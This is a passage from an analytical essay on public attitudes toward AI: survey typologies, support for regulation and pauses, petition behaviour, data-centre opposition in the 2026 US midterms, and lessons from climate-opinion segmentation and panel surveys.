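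In the German data, support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. It also depended on whether they intended to vote for the left or the right. The first result is nearly circular, because saying that a rule is not strict enough is almost the same as saying that you want a rule. However, someone who finds the European rules too strict may still want milder ones.

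The survey also asked whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable, the question closest to the threat view. The researchers identify political alignment and opinions of existing policy as the main influences on support, rather than this fear.

Their result on politics also differs from that of the seven-country study, which included Germany. A party's position on a particular European law could influence its voters even if people on the left and right agree that AI needs some kind of regulation.

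### When nearly everyone agrees

Knowing a person's type can hardly help predict an opinion as widely shared as support for keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten of the 2,140 adults in the AP-NORC poll held this view, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

Suppose half the population holds the threat view, 30% the companion view and 20% the indifference view. Suppose also that 90% of threat types, 80% of companion types and 55% of indifferent types want AI kept under human control. Overall support is then 80%, so guessing that any given person wants human control would be right 80% of the time. Knowing the person's type wouldn't change the guess or make it more accurate, because most people in every group want human control. The types still account for 11% of the variation in support by the measure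 used in the German study.

Knowing a person's type can improve predictions more when a policy is more divisive. Suppose 70% of the same threat types, 35% of companion types and 20% of indifferent types want to pause AI development. Overall support would be 49.5%, close to the 48% in the September Politico poll. Without knowing anyone's type, the best guess would be right about half the time. Guessing that threat types want a pause and everyone else does not would be right 70.5% of the time.

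These figures are invented, but they can help researchers choose which policies to ask about. A person's type will probably do little to predict support for "human control" but may strongly predict support for a pause, so two researchers who test different policies could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. The choice of question may also explain why Borwein and colleagues found divisions where other surveys found agreement, since their study compared two competing approaches to job losses instead of asking whether the government should do anything.

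A question in the AP-NORC poll drew more disagreement. Labow reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Party therefore partly predicts this opinion, and a person's type would have to predict it better than party does to be useful.

### From opinions to actions

Opinions often fail to predict what people do, and a type that predicts support for a policy may still say little about behaviour.

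Use of AI is the easiest behaviour to study. In Diffusion's British survey, Market Optimists were more likely to use AI than Disengaged Traditionalists. The influence probably runs in both directions, since people who like AI try it and people who find it useful come to like it. A segmentation could separate these effects only by recording people's types before they started using AI. Many people also use AI because their employer tells them to, so the electrician might use a scheduling assistant all day and still fear superintelligence as much as before.

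Most people have not yet given AI much influence over their politics. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide who to vote for.

People can be far less likely to sign a petition than to say they will. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and offered them an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition about AI and automation on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of all respondents did.

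This test favoured a high number of signatures, because everyone received a link to the petition they had chosen. The researchers calculate that the result, scaled up to the whole US population, would mean 6.8 million signatures, but a campaign could expect that many only if someone gave the link to every American individually.

People who chose the balanced petition were the most likely to sign it. Among respondents who had not read any of the study's political statements, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Of the people who signed a petition, 52% signed the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. This means that roughly 10% of those who chose the balanced petition signed it, compared with 6% for the pessimistic petition and 3% for the optimistic one. These rates are approximate because they combine the choices of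 one group with the signatures of the whole sample, and the optimistic rate is based on only about 40 signatures. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that the most worried people are the first to act. Some people may have been reluctant to sign a one-sided statement publicly.

The same study shows that policy preferences and willingness to act can move in opposite directions. Reading a balanced political statement about AI made people 4 points more likely to want politicians to intervene, but about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Reading an optimistic statement also made them about 3 points less willing to sign.

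Types face the same difficulty here as with human control, but in reverse. So few people sign that the best guess for anyone, whatever their type, is that they will not. A type could still be useful to a campaign if, for example, 9% of its members signed and only 1% of other people did. Writing to members of that type would then reach nine times as many signers as sending the same number of letters to other people, though 91% of the recipients would not sign.

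Protest is rarer still. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a website that tracks opposition to data centres. According to the site, at least 268 local groups in 37 states are organising more than 300,000 people, or roughly one American adult in 900. A national survey of 2,000 people would probably include two or three of them, far too few to compare types. To learn which types protest or donate, researchers would do better to survey members of such groups and compare them with their neighbours.

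### The midterm elections of November 2026

The American elections on 3 November looked like a chance to see whether views of AI affected votes. Democrats won control of Congress, and voters supported restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres and related construction. The polls differ widely on how much AI mattered.

| Poll | What voters said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, before the election | How important each of 16 issues was to their vote | AI very important for 44%, in 11th place |
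| CBS News exit poll | How much AI data centres mattered to their vote | A major factor for over half |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI 1%, in last place |

The Pew figures come from *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Pew Research Center, 2026), in which the economy came first, with 84%. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News) reports the exit poll and adds that data centres were not the most important issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, on the 1%.

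These results are compatible. Many voters include AI when they can call any number of issues important, but hardly any pick it when they have to say what drove their vote. A voter may sincerely consider data centres a major factor and still have decided because of the economy. The Cygnal figure is probably the better guide to whether AI changed the result, though even 1% could decide a very close race.

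A hypothetical question produces a much higher figure. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. The candidates in that question differed only on AI, while those in the November election also differed on prices, healthcare and President Trump. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the Democrats' supporters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most.

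Data centres make these votes even harder to connect with views of superintelligence. The nurse might vote against a data centre because it would use too much water, and the shopkeeper because he fears a higher electricity bill. The electrician might oppose it because it would train more powerful AI, or support it because it would give him two years of work. If all three voted against it, nobody could infer their types from their votes.

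*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, in The Conversation, uses an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults to show how common local reasons for opposing data centres are. In the survey, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, which need not include fear of superintelligence. One of the 41 ballot measures, in Kansas, concerned a type of battery storage.

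In the exit poll, however, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But some people may think AI does harm because they live near a noisy data centre.

Living near a data centre may have affected votes separately from any view of AI. According to Mother Jones, a YouGov/Economist poll found that support for Democrats among people living within about a mile of a data centre rose from 54% in May to 61% in October. Nationally, it rose from 53% to 55%. Few people live that close, so the larger change is less certain than it looks. If it is real, researchers would have to compare people who live equally far from a data centre to isolate the effect of the threat view.

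Party affiliation can make a person's view of AI appear to have an effect that it doesn't have. In the October ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. If 100 people from each party all voted for their own party, whatever they thought of AI, 40 of the 64 who saw a high risk would vote Democratic (63%), compared with 60 of the 136 who didn't (44%). Fear of extinction would appear to raise the Democratic vote by 18 percentage points, even though party alone determined how people voted.

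The August survey dealt with part of this problem. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%, and some link remained after the researchers took account of party, ideology and demographics. Opposition to data centres therefore predicted something that party alone did not, which most typologies of AI attitudes have not been shown to do. But the survey measured only voting intentions, and it can't show whether these came before or after the opposition to data centres. A person who had decided to vote Democratic could have adopted the candidate's position afterwards. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, so voters there had plenty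 of opportunity to hear them.

Most people who identified as Republicans told the exit poll that they opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A ballot measure let them vote against a data centre while still supporting their party.

Earlier research also gives reason to doubt that AI changes many votes. Battiston and colleagues cite a study by Borwein and others that found automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way offshoring did. Voters may find it easier to blame a company that moves a factory abroad than one that buys software.

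A better test would use an election, such as a primary, in which candidates from the same party disagreed about superintelligence but agreed on most other things. If threat types then favoured the more cautious candidate, neither party nor data centres could easily explain it.

### A comparison with climate opinion

Climate researchers have used this kind of typology for much longer. Since 2008, a team at Yale and George Mason universities has sorted the American public into "Global Warming's Six Americas": the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive.

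The original version used 36 questions, including some about people's behaviour and the policies they preferred. If the Alarmed support climate policies more than the Dismissive, that is therefore partly because of how the groups were defined. The team later developed a four-question version, which asks how worried people are about global warming, how important it is to them, and how much it will harm them personally and future generations. None of these questions mentions a policy, so the short version allows a fairer test, although the team chose them because they reproduced the original groups well.

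AI researchers could copy two features of the Six Americas work. It uses the same few questions for many years, so researchers can tell whether a group has grown, which they can't do if they create new types for each survey. It also separates the Disengaged, who pay little attention, from the Doubtful and Dismissive, who don't believe the problem is serious. Most AI surveys put inattentive and unconvinced people in the same group.

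The comparison has limits. The six groups run mostly from more to less concerned, so researchers have to show that these groups, too, predict more than a simple concern score does. American opinion on climate change is also strongly divided by party, so party already predicts much of what people want. Opinion on AI is less partisan so far, and types could add more there. But people have discussed climate change for decades, while many people answering a survey on superintelligence may be forming an opinion as they go, which makes types based on their answers less likely to last.

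### Whether people keep their type

A person's type cannot predict much about their policy support or behaviour next year if they have changed type by then. To find out whether people change type, researchers need to survey the same people more than once, which is called a panel survey.

Magistro's new project will use four short surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months to track beliefs about AI and work. If YouGov interviews the same people each time, the project could show how many Substituters become Complementers, and whether their policy preferences change with their beliefs. With new people each time, it can show only whether each group has grown or shrunk.

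Existing panels could provide an answer sooner. AP-NORC draws its respondents from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel, and Pew has its own. Either could look for members who answered questions about AI before September 2026 and ask them the same questions again. That would show whether the people alarmed by the autumn's warnings had previously been unconcerned or already worried.

Researchers would have to allow for classification errors. Suppose each survey places 80% of people in their true group and divides the other 20% equally between two wrong ones. Even if nobody changes type, the chance of placing a person in the same group twice is

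0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

About a third of people would appear to have switched type. Latent transition analysis, which extends latent class analysis to repeated surveys, models classification errors to estimate how many people really changed.

Researchers could also use a panel to carry out the full test described at the start. They would record each person's type, party and concern score in one year, then check a year later who had signed a petition, given money to a campaign or voted in a primary. Public records could confirm some of this, since American states record who voted, though not for whom, and federal campaigns disclose the names of larger donors. Measuring behaviour this way would be more reliable than asking people what they intend to do, since most of those who said they would sign a petition about AI never signed it.
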